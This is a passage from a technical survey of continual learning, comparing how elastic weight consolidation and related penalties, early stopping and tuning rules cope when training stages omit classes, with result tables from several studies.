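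Here xᵢ is the number that connection i receives when the trained network processes an image, and wᵢ is the connection's weight. If a connection usually receives 0.5 and has a weight of 2, its importance is 1. For a bias, the importance is the average size of its unit's output. The calculation needs no gradients, and the importances from successive stages are added together.

Kutalev used each measure in EWC's quadratic penalty and also in a simpler method called weight velocity attenuation, which leaves the loss alone and shortens each weight's training steps:

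wᵢ ← wᵢ − (α / (1 + λSᵢ)) · ∂L/∂wᵢ

The learning rate α sets the normal step length. A weight with λSᵢ = 9 moves at a tenth of its normal speed, and a weight with no importance moves at full speed. Kutalev and Lapina (2022), in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues*, contrast this with EWC's penalty, which has no slope at the old weights. The penalty therefore doesn't restrain the first step of a new stage, but it pulls important weights back afterwards. Attenuation slows every step of an important weight but never pulls the weight back, so enough training can move it any distance.

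In the experiment with complete class coverage, Kutalev trained fully connected networks of various depths on permuted MNIST. Averaged over ten runs, all four methods retained what they had learned in earlier stages about equally well, with attenuation slightly behind the penalty. The choice of importance measure hardly mattered, because for any strength λ used with the Fisher values, Kutalev could find another λ that worked just as well with the signal values.

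For partial coverage, Kutalev trained the networks on digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, again averaging over ten runs. Accuracy on the first five digits fell sharply under all four methods. The two methods that used the signal measure kept about 35% of what the network had learned, more than the two that used Fisher information. Stopping the second stage early preserved more, but choosing when to stop required test images of the old digits.

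So the two importance measures were interchangeable with complete coverage but not with partial coverage. Kutalev doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the Fisher values of the weights that feed the outputs for 5 to 9 are close to zero after the first stage. The signal through those weights can still be large, because it depends on the features and weights rather than the probabilities. A method that uses the signal would then slow the rise of the new outputs as well as the fall of the old ones. This would improve accuracy on the old digits but reduce it somewhat on the new ones.

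Kutalev concludes that consolidation methods solve the problem only if each stage includes examples for every output. Two experiments on small networks and one easy dataset can't establish a rule that general, and the experiments differ in more than coverage. Shuffling the pixels makes the stages of permuted MNIST look unrelated, whereas ordinary digits share strokes and curves, so training on a 7 is more likely to disturb the network's answer for a 1. Kutalev also did not test the network with the choice restricted to the old digits, so the collapse could include lost knowledge of those digits as well as failed comparisons between old and new ones. Hidekel and Raviv later separated these effects on the same split and found that, for EWC, most of the damage was in the comparisons between old and new digits.

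The study does show that success on permuted MNIST is a poor predictor of performance when training stages leave out classes. In a follow-up, Kutalev and Lapina trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 150 units on ten permutations, and found that the best λ for attenuation hardly depended on the number of stages. They suggest tuning λ on a short sequence and reusing it on a longer one of similar structure. All their stages contain all ten digits, so the experiment provides no evidence that this advice works when some classes are missing from a stage.

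### The same images with different labels

Van de Ven and Tolias avoid the difference in images by using the same images in three settings that differ in what the network must determine about them. They ran all three on both split MNIST and permuted MNIST. In the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, the network must identify both the digit and the shuffle, so a 2 under the third shuffle and a 2 under the fourth belong to different classes. Ten stages of ten digits make 100 classes, and each stage has examples of only ten, all of them new.

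All the methods used the same network, with two hidden layers of 400 units for split MNIST and 1,000 for permuted MNIST. Each stage had 2,000 training steps on split MNIST and 5,000 on permuted MNIST, with 128 images per step. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all stages, from 20 runs. Online EWC replaces EWC's separate penalties for earlier stages with a single penalty, which is centred on the latest weights and uses a running sum of Fisher values.

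| Method | Split: stage label given | Split: even or odd? | Split: which digit? | Permuted: stage label given | Permuted: which digit? | Permuted: which digit and shuffle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 33.9 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
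| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

On split MNIST, EWC reaches 98.6% accuracy with the stage label and 20.0% when the network must identify the digit without it. A network that correctly classifies only the last of the five digit pairs would also score about 20%, and random guessing among the ten digits would score 10%. The three penalties preserved no more accuracy on the first eight digits than training without a penalty.

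The permuted results give the clearest comparison of coverage in this study. On the same images, EWC scores 94.3% when the ten outputs recur in every stage and 25.0% when each stage brings new ones. Having to identify the shuffle as well as the digit does not in itself make the problem harder, because joint training scores 97.6% on both versions. The penalties do slightly better here than on split MNIST. One likely reason is that shuffling makes the images of different stages almost unrelated, so training on a new image changes the outputs for an old one less than it does with ordinary digits. A network that recognised only the last stage would score about 10%, so online EWC's 33.9% includes a fair number of correct answers from earlier stages.

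The even-or-odd version of split MNIST also has complete coverage, but the penalties scored only about 5 points more than fine-tuning. Guessing would give 50%, so EWC's 64.0% is a weak result. Each output stands for different digits in different stages. The "even" output stands for 0 in the first stage and 2 in the next, and images of 0 never return. Learning in the last stage that a 9 is odd may also push the network towards calling a 4 odd. Kutalev's rule therefore holds in only one direction. Missing outputs made the penalties fail in both of van de Ven and Tolias's class-incremental tests, but covering every output was not enough to make them work.

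Poor tuning can't explain the 20%. Van de Ven and Tolias tried a wide range of penalty strengths and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the test images of all the stages. A real incremental learner couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the old images, but they wanted to see how well the penalties could do at best. The chosen strengths were several orders of magnitude larger than those in other papers. Two digits are so easy to tell apart that the gradients almost vanish by the end of a stage, so the Fisher values are tiny and λ has to be very large. With these strengths, EWC did well when it was given the stage label, although several earlier studies had reported poor results in that setting. No strength helped when EWC had to identify the digit without the label.

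The later study by van de Ven and colleagues repeated split MNIST, randomly assigning digits to stages in each run. EWC scored 20.6% and synaptic intelligence 21.2%, against 19.9% for fine-tuning and 98.2% for joint training. Results hardly differed between a softmax that included all ten units from the start and one that added units as their classes arrived. The penalties therefore fail whether new outputs are added with their classes, as Lesort and colleagues assume, or are present throughout, as the Bayesian derivation of EWC requires.

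### Features that training cannot destroy

A network could also fail on old classes because later training has ruined the features it needs to recognise them. One way to test this is to train the feature extractor on other data first and then freeze it. Van de Ven and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, which they divided into ten stages of ten classes. They trained the network's convolutional layers (the early layers, which detect local patterns in an image) on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other classes, and froze them. Only the two large layers above them and the output layer kept learning. For all the methods they compared, freezing the early layers worked as well as or better than letting them change.

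With the stage label, EWC scored 76.3%, close to joint training's 78.8% and well above fine-tuning's 61.4%. Without it, EWC scored 8.2%, fine-tuning 7.7% and joint training 49.8%. EWC's result with the label is less impressive than it looks, because ten separate small networks with the same total number of weights scored 76.8%.

Van de Ven and colleagues also ran a version with complete coverage, in which ten shared outputs stand for the first to the tenth class of whichever stage an image belongs to. EWC scored 21.7%, compared with 18.4% for fine-tuning and 46.9% for joint training. As with even and odd digits, each output has to represent unrelated images from stage to stage, and covering all the outputs did little to help EWC's penalty.

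De Haan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on three datasets. For split MNIST, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, they froze a standard pretrained 18-layer image network and trained only one hidden layer and the output layer on top. They trained for 20 passes through the data at each stage and tuned each method separately. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

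| Method | Split MNIST: with label | Split MNIST: without | Split CIFAR-10: with label | Split CIFAR-10: without | Split Tiny-ImageNet: with label | Split Tiny-ImageNet: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 97.2 | 19.8 | 95.5 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 99.2 | 20.2 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 4.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.5 | 19.7 | 92.6 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
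| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

On CIFAR-10 without the label, EWC scores 20.9% and joint training scores 92.2% on the same frozen features. The features are therefore good enough to tell all ten classes apart, and because they were frozen, losing them cannot be the cause of EWC's low score. The test does not show that the whole fault is in the output layer, since the hidden layer above the features could still change. De Haan and colleagues also found that when the network trained with online EWC was wrong, it gave nearly all the probability to the classes of the last stage.

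The small differences between the penalties and fine-tuning are weak evidence that either works better. On CIFAR-10, EWC scored 20.9%, varying by about 1 point between runs, and online EWC scored 21.2%, varying by about 2. The fine-tuned networks were also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, while the others used Adam, which adapts the step length for each weight.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, EWC scores only 34.2% even with the stage label, which removes all competition between stages. Joint training scores 82.0%. The penalty failed to preserve the distinctions within each stage, although the features below the trained layers were fixed. The missing comparisons between stages are therefore only part of the problem on this dataset, and supplying the stage label does not make the penalties effective, although it does with digits.

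Pretraining gives the network features for classes it has not yet been trained on, which may make the test artificial. Masana and colleagues instead trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 from scratch, again in ten stages of ten classes, and averaged the results over ten runs. They also tuned more strictly than van de Ven and Tolias, setting each method's strength at each stage using only that stage's data, as would be necessary in practice. The table gives average accuracy after the tenth stage for methods that store no old images.

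| Method | Stage label given | No stage label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 10.1 |
| EWC | 56.7 | 13.1 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 53.1 | 13.6 |
| Memory aware synapses | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| Riemannian Walk | 49.3 | 14.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 76.6 | 30.2 |

EWC scores about 18 points higher than fine-tuning with the label, but only 3 points higher without it. The gain without the label was small from the beginning. After two stages, EWC scored 39.8% and fine-tuning 38.2%, and after five they scored 21.9% and 18.6%. All the penalties do slightly better than fine-tuning. The four methods that weight changes by importance finish within a point of each other, so the choice of importance measure makes almost no difference, as one would expect if the measure is not the problem.

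These gains are small, and a much simpler baseline beat all four penalties. Masana and colleagues trained the network on the first ten classes, froze everything except the output layer, and at each later stage trained only the new classes' output weights. This network learned no features from the last 90 classes, yet it scored 14.4%. Fine-tuning's 10.1% also comes from a version that leaves the old classes' output weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, which lets new images push the old outputs down, scored 7.9%.

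Learning without Forgetting, which does not use a weight penalty, does much better. It passes each new image through a saved copy of the old network and trains the current network to reproduce the copy's outputs for the old classes. The method stores no old images, but it trains the outputs for old and new classes together on real images. Its success depends on the new images resembling the old ones. When van de Ven and Tolias ran it on class-incremental MNIST, it scored 23.9% on the split digits and 22.6% on the permuted ones. They attribute its difficulty with permuted digits to the shuffling, which makes images from different stages uncorrelated.

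### One class at a time, and five hundred stages

Soon after EWC was published, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) objected in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that researchers had tested it mainly on MNIST. They compared it with other methods on MNIST, photographs of 200 bird species, and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. For the birds and sounds, the networks received features from a large pretrained network instead of the raw data.

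In one experiment, every stage contained all the classes, with the inputs shuffled differently each time. In another, the network learned half of the classes together and then the rest one by one. When a stage has only one class, the network can get every training example right by always giving the same answer, so it doesn't have to learn to tell the new class from any other.

After each training stage, Kemker and colleagues measured a method's accuracy on all the material so far and divided it by the accuracy of a network trained on everything at once. They averaged these ratios over the stages, so a score of 1 means no loss from learning in stages. Averaged over the three datasets, EWC scored 0.586 with shuffled inputs and 0.087 when new classes were added one at a time.

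An unprotected network's score also dropped, from 0.594 with complete coverage to 0.085 with single-class stages. The single-class stages were far harder for both networks, and on average EWC helped in neither condition. With complete coverage, its results depended on the dataset. It beat the unprotected network on MNIST (0.746 against 0.702) and on the birds (0.762 against 0.635), but did much worse on the sounds (0.251 against 0.446). Kemker and colleagues' results show how damaging partial coverage is, but they are weaker evidence that EWC works when coverage is complete.

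Their separate scores for old and new material show two ways a penalty can fail. On MNIST with single-class stages, EWC learned every new digit perfectly but kept only 0.1% of its accuracy on the first five. On the birds, it learned none of the new species and kept only about 10% of its accuracy on the first hundred. The bird result combines forgetting with intransigence, the failure to learn new classes, although the two are supposed to trade off against each other.

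In a third experiment, the network learned birds and then sounds, or the reverse. EWC did best of all the methods, scoring 0.913 against 0.600 for the unprotected network. Kemker and colleagues suggest that EWC works well when the two stages have little in common. This agrees with Masip and colleagues' toy network, where stages that used separate features did not interfere. Each stage covered different classes, but the result may not show that EWC works with partial coverage, because the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the network could answer "bird" to a sound. If it couldn't, the experiment is closer to task-incremental learning.

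In *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023), Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues built a generator of simple two-dimensional shapes that can supply new classes indefinitely. Their test has 500 stages, each with ten new shapes. Each shape appears in 625 versions, which combine five sizes, five orientations, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions. EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting all deteriorated rapidly after only ten stages.

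Some of that decline comes from averaging over more stages. A network that classifies only the last stage's classes correctly scores 50% after two stages, 10% after ten and 0.2% after 500, so average accuracy falls steeply even if the forgetting per stage stays the same. Short benchmarks make such a network look better than it is, since it still scores 20% on split MNIST.

Dziadzio and colleagues also trained a network on the same sequence of shapes to predict each shape's size, orientation and position instead of its class. These outputs keep their meaning in every stage, and every stage covers their full range of values. The network had no protection against forgetting, yet it improved as more shapes arrived, while a classifier with protection failed on the same images. The two networks had different targets and training losses, so coverage wasn't the only difference between them.

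### Classes that come back

Most of these experiments share features that are rare in real data. No class returns after its stage ends. The stages have sharp boundaries, which EWC depends on because it calculates the Fisher values at the end of each stage. Within each dataset, the classes have about the same number of examples, roughly 6,000 images for each MNIST digit and 500 for each CIFAR-100 class, and most of the sequences divide the classes evenly among the stages.

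*Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) argues that tests in which classes never return "artificially exacerbate catastrophic forgetting", since in many real settings earlier material reappears and reduces forgetting. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, give the example of a factory inspection system. Flawless products and common defects appear throughout production, so the system rehearses them even if no one plans it.

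Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) made class coverage adjustable in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*. Their generator divides a dataset into blocks, each with images of a single class, and assigns the same number of blocks to every stage. With ten classes and five stages, two blocks per stage gives split MNIST, and ten blocks per stage gives stages that each contain all ten digits. Intermediate numbers of blocks give stages that share some classes. Each image appears exactly once in the sequence at every setting, so changing the number of blocks per stage changes only how the images are arranged.

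Hemati and colleagues ran fine-tuning, EWC and several other methods across the range of class coverage on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with an 18-layer network and three runs each. Fine-tuning, which forgets everything when the classes never return, improved as coverage widened. EWC did little better than fine-tuning. Of the λ values they tried (0.1, 1, 10 and 100), the smallest, which barely restrains the weights, worked best on both datasets. Large values lowered EWC's accuracy to that of fine-tuning. Hemati and colleagues conclude that the returning classes already keep the network stable, and that only Learning without Forgetting improved on this among the methods without stored images.

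This is the cleanest variation of coverage in any of the experiments, but it does not reproduce the simple contrast in which EWC works with complete coverage and fails with partial coverage. The reason is probably that when every stage is a random sample of all the classes, with no shuffled pixels or other change in the images, the stages differ only by chance and a network has little to forget. Fine-tuning does well there, so a penalty does not help. On permuted MNIST the images change while the outputs stay the same, so a network can forget earlier stages and EWC can reduce that forgetting. The penalties seem to help only in this second kind of sequence, and even then not always, as the even-or-odd digits show.

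Hemati and colleagues also ran sequences of 500 stages on CIFAR-100 in which each class, after its first appearance, had a 20% chance of being in any later stage. Early on, accuracy on a class fell to zero as soon as a stage omitted it. Later, the same absence did much less harm, and the network gradually accumulated knowledge of classes missing from the current stage. Fine-tuning trailed a network that also trained on stored images by about 25 points after 100 stages and by 7 points after 500. Each pair of classes appears together about once in 25 stages, so the network eventually trains on nearly all the comparisons that split designs leave out. These repeated comparisons prevented much of the forgetting that the penalties fail to prevent.

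That recovery depends on how often a class returns. In another set of sequences, some CIFAR-100 classes appeared in every stage after their first, and the rest appeared in only one stage in ten. When the rare classes made up a tenth of the total, fine-tuning ended with 58.0% accuracy over all classes but 5.0% on those absent from the last stage. When they made up half, the figures were 40.8% and 8.0%. Average accuracy hides this forgetting because it mostly counts classes the network has just seen. In the factory, flawless products and common defects would keep the average high while the system forgot the rare defects between appearances.

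## Experiments with early stopping

At the start of a new stage, a network still recognises the old classes but not the new ones. By the end, it usually recognises only the new ones. In the earlier example with one old and one new image, the network classified both correctly for about six steps in between. Early stopping means ending the new stage in that interval, at the step where accuracy across all classes is highest.

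Early stopping works much like a consolidation method that gives every weight the same importance. Both are difficult to tune in practice because the experimenter has to set their strength without any images of the old classes.

### Why stopping early acts like a penalty

Consider a single direction in weight space. The new stage starts at the old value a, and the new loss is (h/2)(w − b)², which is lowest at b and has curvature h. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to b by 1 − ηh. After t steps, the weight has covered this share of the distance from a to b:

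1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ

Now suppose the network trains to the end, but with a penalty of (c/2)(w − a)² added to the loss. The total slope, h(w − b) + c(w − a), is zero where the weight has covered the share

h / (h + c)

With c = 1/(ηt), both expressions are about ηht when ηht is small and close to 1 when it is large. So t steps at learning rate η act roughly like a pull towards the starting weights of strength 1/(ηt), the same for every weight. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) restates this argument and credits it to Bishop (1995).

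The match is least accurate between the two extremes. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and 10 steps, so the rule gives c = 1.

| Curvature h | Distance covered with early stopping | Distance covered with a penalty of strength 1 | Penalty strength that matches early stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 65% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% | 0.005 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, prove the exact match for linear regression over a sequence of stages. Each direction needs its own penalty strength:

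c = h(1 − ηh)ᵗ / (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)

This formula gives the last column of the table. Early stopping barely limits movement in the steep directions, where the new loss falls fastest. The equivalence between early stopping and a penalty is even looser for classifiers. According to *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023), early stopping and a weak penalty can lead to different solutions over a sequence of stages when a stage has more than one example.

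Early stopping uses no information about the old stage, so it can't steer changes away from the weights that mattered there. In Hidekel and Raviv's linear analysis, training on a single new example shifted the old prediction by 0.8 times the correction to the new one, however strong the uniform penalty was. Early stopping leaves that ratio unchanged too, because every step moves the weights in the same direction. It can still help a classifier, whose answer depends only on which logit is highest. A small correction may be enough to classify the new image correctly without misclassifying the old one.

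Weight velocity attenuation shortens the steps of important weights, so combining it with early stopping makes the pull differ from weight to weight. If the weights don't interact, the same derivation gives weight i a pull of strength (1 + λSᵢ)/(αt), where Sᵢ is the weight's importance and α is the normal learning rate.

### Accuracy at the best moment

Kutalev tried this combination by training a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. With attenuation based on signal strength and training stopped at the best moment, total accuracy reached about 75%, compared with about 98% for joint training. At 75%, the network must have recognised at least about half of the digits in each group.

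Finding that moment required using test images of the old digits, which the setting forbids. The 75% was therefore reached at some point during training, but it does not show what a learner without old data would achieve.

De Haan and colleagues recorded the path of the weights while training a network on two stages of split MNIST. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units, which made it small enough to calculate the full Fisher matrix. Starting from the same first-stage weights, they trained on the second stage with no protection against forgetting, with EWC, or with a penalty that used the full matrix. They adjusted training so that every method reached 90% accuracy on the second stage after the same number of steps.

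In all three cases, the loss over old and new classes together fell, levelled off and then rose, as the derivation predicts. A better importance estimate did not remove the need to stop training early.

The turning point is hard to find because it depends on the slopes of both the old and the new loss, and the new images give only the slope of the new one. One could estimate the old slope from the Fisher values, as EWC's penalty does, but that estimate is far too small once the new logits have risen on old images, so a stopping rule based on it would stop too late.

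### Stopping without the old images

Pfülb and Gepperth enforced the ban on old data in their experiment. Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic forgetting*, compared two protocols on MNIST. They split the ten digits five and five in eight ways, and nine and one in three ways. Each stage lasted 2,500 steps, with 100 images per step.

In the protocol they call "prescient", the experimenter knows both stages throughout. They tried networks with two or three hidden layers of 200, 400 or 800 units, and several learning rates for each stage. They reported the highest accuracy on all ten digits that any configuration reached at any step of the second stage.

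In the "realistic" protocol, they chose the layers and the first learning rate by accuracy on the first-stage digits alone. They stopped the second stage at the first step where accuracy on the new digits exceeded 99% of its peak. This rule is sensible when only new images are available, because it stops training almost as soon as the network has learned the new classes. The table gives the range of accuracy (%) on all ten digits across the splits.

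| Method | Five and five: prescient | Five and five: realistic | Nine and one: prescient | Nine and one: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, no protection | 58–69 | 47–50 | 86–87 | 10–23 |
| EWC | 89–94 | 48–62 | 100 | 82–97 |

EWC nearly solves the five-and-five problem when the stopping point is chosen in hindsight, but otherwise it does little better than a network that can classify only five digits. The hindsight result means that training with EWC can pass through weights that classify about nine in ten digits correctly, old and new. Training has usually moved past those weights by the time accuracy on the new digits is near its peak.

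The realistic protocol was still slightly generous because, after stopping each run, Pfülb and colleagues kept the second-stage learning rate that gave the best accuracy on all ten digits, which requires test images of the old digits. They acknowledge that the 99% threshold was arbitrary, but they found the same trend with other thresholds. They set EWC's λ to one divided by the second-stage learning rate, a choice that appears in the code they used but not in the original EWC paper. Other values gave very similar results.

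### Nine datasets and a second method

A larger study, *A Comprehensive, Application-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in DNNs* (Pfülb and Gepperth, 2019), used ten classes from each of nine image datasets, including handwritten digits and letters, clothes, fruit, house numbers and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Pfülb and Gepperth again chose the network using only the first stage's classes. They then trained it on the new classes for ten passes through the data, and recorded accuracy on all ten classes at the best moment and at the end. Only the accuracy at the end is consistent with the ban on old data, because finding the best moment requires old images.

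Pfülb and Gepperth also tested incremental moment matching (IMM), which keeps the network from the first stage, trains a second one on the new classes, and merges the two sets of weights. A constant α sets how much each network contributes. One version averages the weights, and another, mode-IMM, uses Fisher information to determine which network's value counts more for each weight. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the worst split of each kind. It includes mode-IMM for the six datasets on which they could run it.

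| Dataset | Five and five: EWC, best moment | Five and five: EWC, end | Five and five: mode-IMM | Nine and one: EWC, best moment | Nine and one: EWC, end | Nine and one: mode-IMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 31 | 84 | 99 | 71 | 87 |
| MADBase (Arabic digits) | 40 | 26 | 91 | 99 | 70 | 91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55 | 47 | 70 | 85 | 50 | 78 |
| Devanagari letters | 40 | 23 | 73 | 88 | 9 | 85 |
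| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 20 | 31 | 36 | 20 | 43 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28 | 16 | 56 | 26 | 10 | 60 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 36 | 8 | – | 92 | 51 | – |
| NotMNIST (printed letters) | 57 | 50 | – | 88 | 31 | – |
| Fruits 360 | 34 | 3 | – | 55 | 13 | – |

When the second stage adds one class to nine, a network that learns nothing new can still score about 90%, so Pfülb and Gepperth count a result as successful only if it exceeds that level. EWC's 88% on Devanagari and NotMNIST is no better than skipping the second stage. On some splits, accuracy peaked at the start of that stage, before the network had learned the new class. EWC clearly gained from the second stage on the digit datasets MNIST and MADBase, where it reached 99%, and gained slightly on EMNIST. Even there, accuracy fell to between 51% and 71% by the end.

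On the five-and-five splits, EWC's final score was often below 50%, so it had lost the old classes without fully learning the new ones. On MNIST it finished at 31%, compared with 48% for an unprotected network.

EWC did poorly on these splits even when measured at the best step. Its worst result on MNIST at that step was 50%, compared with 89% in the prescient protocol of the smaller study. Both figures depend on old images to find the best step, but in the prescient protocol the experimenters also chose the layers and the first-stage learning rate with hindsight. The two studies differ in other ways, such as training length, but the gap suggests that the choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of stopping point.

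IMM did far better than EWC on most of the five-and-five splits, though it remained well short of joint training. Its results also depend on old data, because Pfülb and Gepperth chose α by testing the merged network on both groups of classes. The best α could not be predicted from the relative sizes of the two stages. Calculating the Fisher values for IMM could take more than four hours and eight gigabytes of memory, so the table has gaps.

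Neither study found forgetting on two stages of permuted MNIST, even in plain networks stopped by the realistic rule. Because there was no forgetting to prevent, that test can't show whether a stopping rule works.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Choosing the strength of a consolidation penalty presents the same problem. A weak penalty allows large changes, as a long stage does, and a strong one allows only small changes, as a short stage does. Researchers usually choose λ by running the whole sequence many times and comparing accuracy on held-out images from every stage. Van de Ven and Tolias stress that this breaks the rule that a learner visits each stage once and in order. The same objection applies to the stopping points above.

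*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) describes why the strengths of a uniform penalty are hard to choose in linear regression. The best set of strengths depends on the data from every stage, including future ones. At stage t, the learner has only the current data and its previous estimate, so standard techniques such as cross-validation may be invalid. The paper leaves open how to design a replacement.

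In a simpler regression setting, Zhao and colleagues assume that one underlying rule generates the data in every stage. The best penalty in each direction is then the amount of information that earlier stages provided about that direction, divided by the number of new examples, apart from a small term for the starting point. This penalty can be calculated from stored curvature matrices, without the old data, and training with it is about as accurate as joint training. Early stopping does equally well if each direction has a suitable learning rate. A penalty with the same strength in every direction can do arbitrarily worse.

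The formula relies on the curvature of the old loss being the same at every setting of the weights. This holds in linear regression, so a stored curvature matrix remains correct, but in a softmax classifier the curvature changes as the new logits rise.

Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, derive that when early stopping uses a fixed number of steps N in each of T stages, the best learning rate shrinks roughly as ln T/(NT). With that rate, early stopping matches the best uniform penalty as the number of stages grows. An engineer could tune the learning rate on 10 stages and multiply it by about 0.03 for 1,000 stages.

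They confirmed the scaling on MNIST images, with linear models and a small neural network that predicted whether a digit was below 5. All the stages sampled the same problem, so no stage was missing a class. The theory also gives a reason not to extend the stopping rule to missing classes. Early stopping helps here because the labels are noisy or the underlying rule varies from stage to stage. Without either kind of noise, it is best to train each stage to convergence. But when classes are missing, training to convergence erases what the model learned about the old ones, even if every label is correct.

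### Rules that use only the new stage

Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026), in *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, choose λ using the new stage's data. They first train without a penalty to find the best accuracy the network can reach on the new classes. Then they start with a λ so large that the network learns nothing, and lower it step by step until accuracy on the new classes reaches a set share of that best value. This gives the strongest penalty that still allows the required learning, much as the 99% stopping rule gives the shortest training time that reaches the required accuracy.

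Suresh and colleagues applied the procedure to a version of memory aware synapses that relaxes the penalty on weights the new stage also needs. They tested it on home-assistant requests, with five new intents in each stage and a threshold of 90% accuracy on the new classes. It had the highest average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of the methods they compared, at 34.2 out of 100. All the methods fell far short of joint training, and even the best one lost about 67 points on earlier stages. The threshold guarantees that the network learns the new classes, but the procedure does not measure how many old ones it has lost.

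Another option is to tune settings on a sequence where old data are available and then reuse them. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) allows repeated training on the first few stages for this purpose, then fixes the settings for the rest of the stream. In one comparison, EWC ended with an average performance of 4.8%, against 58.6% for joint training. The tuning protocol doesn't use later stages to choose settings, but the learner must hold the data from several early stages at once.

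Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tune on one dataset and test on another with the same number of stages and classes per stage. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and five class orders. Across more than 8,000 class-incremental experiments, most of the recent methods failed to match their reported performance, and several did worse than older ones. Without pretraining, three of the newest methods did worse than three older ones when both datasets were sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The study shows that settings chosen in hindsight inflate results even for methods that cope with missing classes. It mainly tested methods that store old images or start from pretrained networks, so it does not show how EWC would perform.

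As a compromise, Pfülb and Gepperth suggest keeping a small subset of the old images to decide when to stop EWC or how to merge networks in IMM, although an engineer who may keep old images can also train on them. The subset need not be large. An accuracy of 50% measured on 100 old images has a standard error of 5 points, and an estimate that rough could still be useful because EWC's accuracy usually declined gradually and small changes in α made little difference to IMM.

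## Studies of which part of the network is damaged

When a network labels an image of an old class as a new one, it may have lost the features that distinguish the old class, or it may still have them but give a new class a higher score. Accuracy is equally low in both cases. A network that has lost the features must learn the class again, while one that still has them may need only a small correction to its outputs.

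### The stage and the class within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, separate these possibilities with an identity from probability theory. If every class belongs to exactly one stage, then

P(class | image) = P(stage | image) × P(class | stage, image)

In a softmax network, the stage probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the classes in that stage. The within-stage probability is the probability the network would give a class if that stage's classes were the only options. Task-incremental learning tests only the within-stage probability, because the task label gives the stage.

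Suppose an image of old class 1 has logits of 5 and 1 for old classes 1 and 2, and 9 and 4 for new classes 3 and 4. Class 1's within-stage probability, computed over the old classes alone, is 0.98, so the network tells the two old classes apart almost perfectly. But the stage probability, the total for both old classes, is only 0.018. Class 1 therefore has an overall probability of about 0.018, and the network predicts class 3. Raising the within-stage probability to 1 would hardly change this. Adding 5 to both old logits leaves the within-stage probability at 0.98 but raises the stage probability to 0.73, and the network then predicts class 1.

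The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the cross-entropy loss on an image is a loss for the stage plus a loss for the class within the stage, here about 4.01 and 0.02. Since neither part can be negative, Kim and colleagues prove that a model has a low class-incremental loss if and only if both parts are low. The result applies to any finished classifier, including one that never calculates a stage probability explicitly. It does not explain how training could lower the stage loss without old images.

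Choosing the stage is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, which is recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows. Suppose each stage has a detector that estimates whether an image belongs to it, and the detectors' outputs are rescaled to sum to 1 to give the stage probabilities. If every detector has a loss of at most δ, the bound that Kim and colleagues prove for the stage loss comes to n(e^δ − 1) for n stages. With δ at 0.1 and five stages, the bound is 0.53, which guarantees the correct stage a probability of at least 0.59. With fifty stages, the bound is 5.3 and the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.005. This is a worst case, but it suggests that detectors must improve as stages are added. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) argues that ordinary detectors are also a poor fit because they do not use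 information that an incremental learner has. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2023) applies the decomposition to pretrained networks.

Hidekel and Raviv's results on the digits fit this division. EWC preserved most of the within-stage knowledge but not the stage probability. Fine-tuning without protection ruined both in their small network, which was trained from scratch.

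### Fine-tuning on half of the known classes

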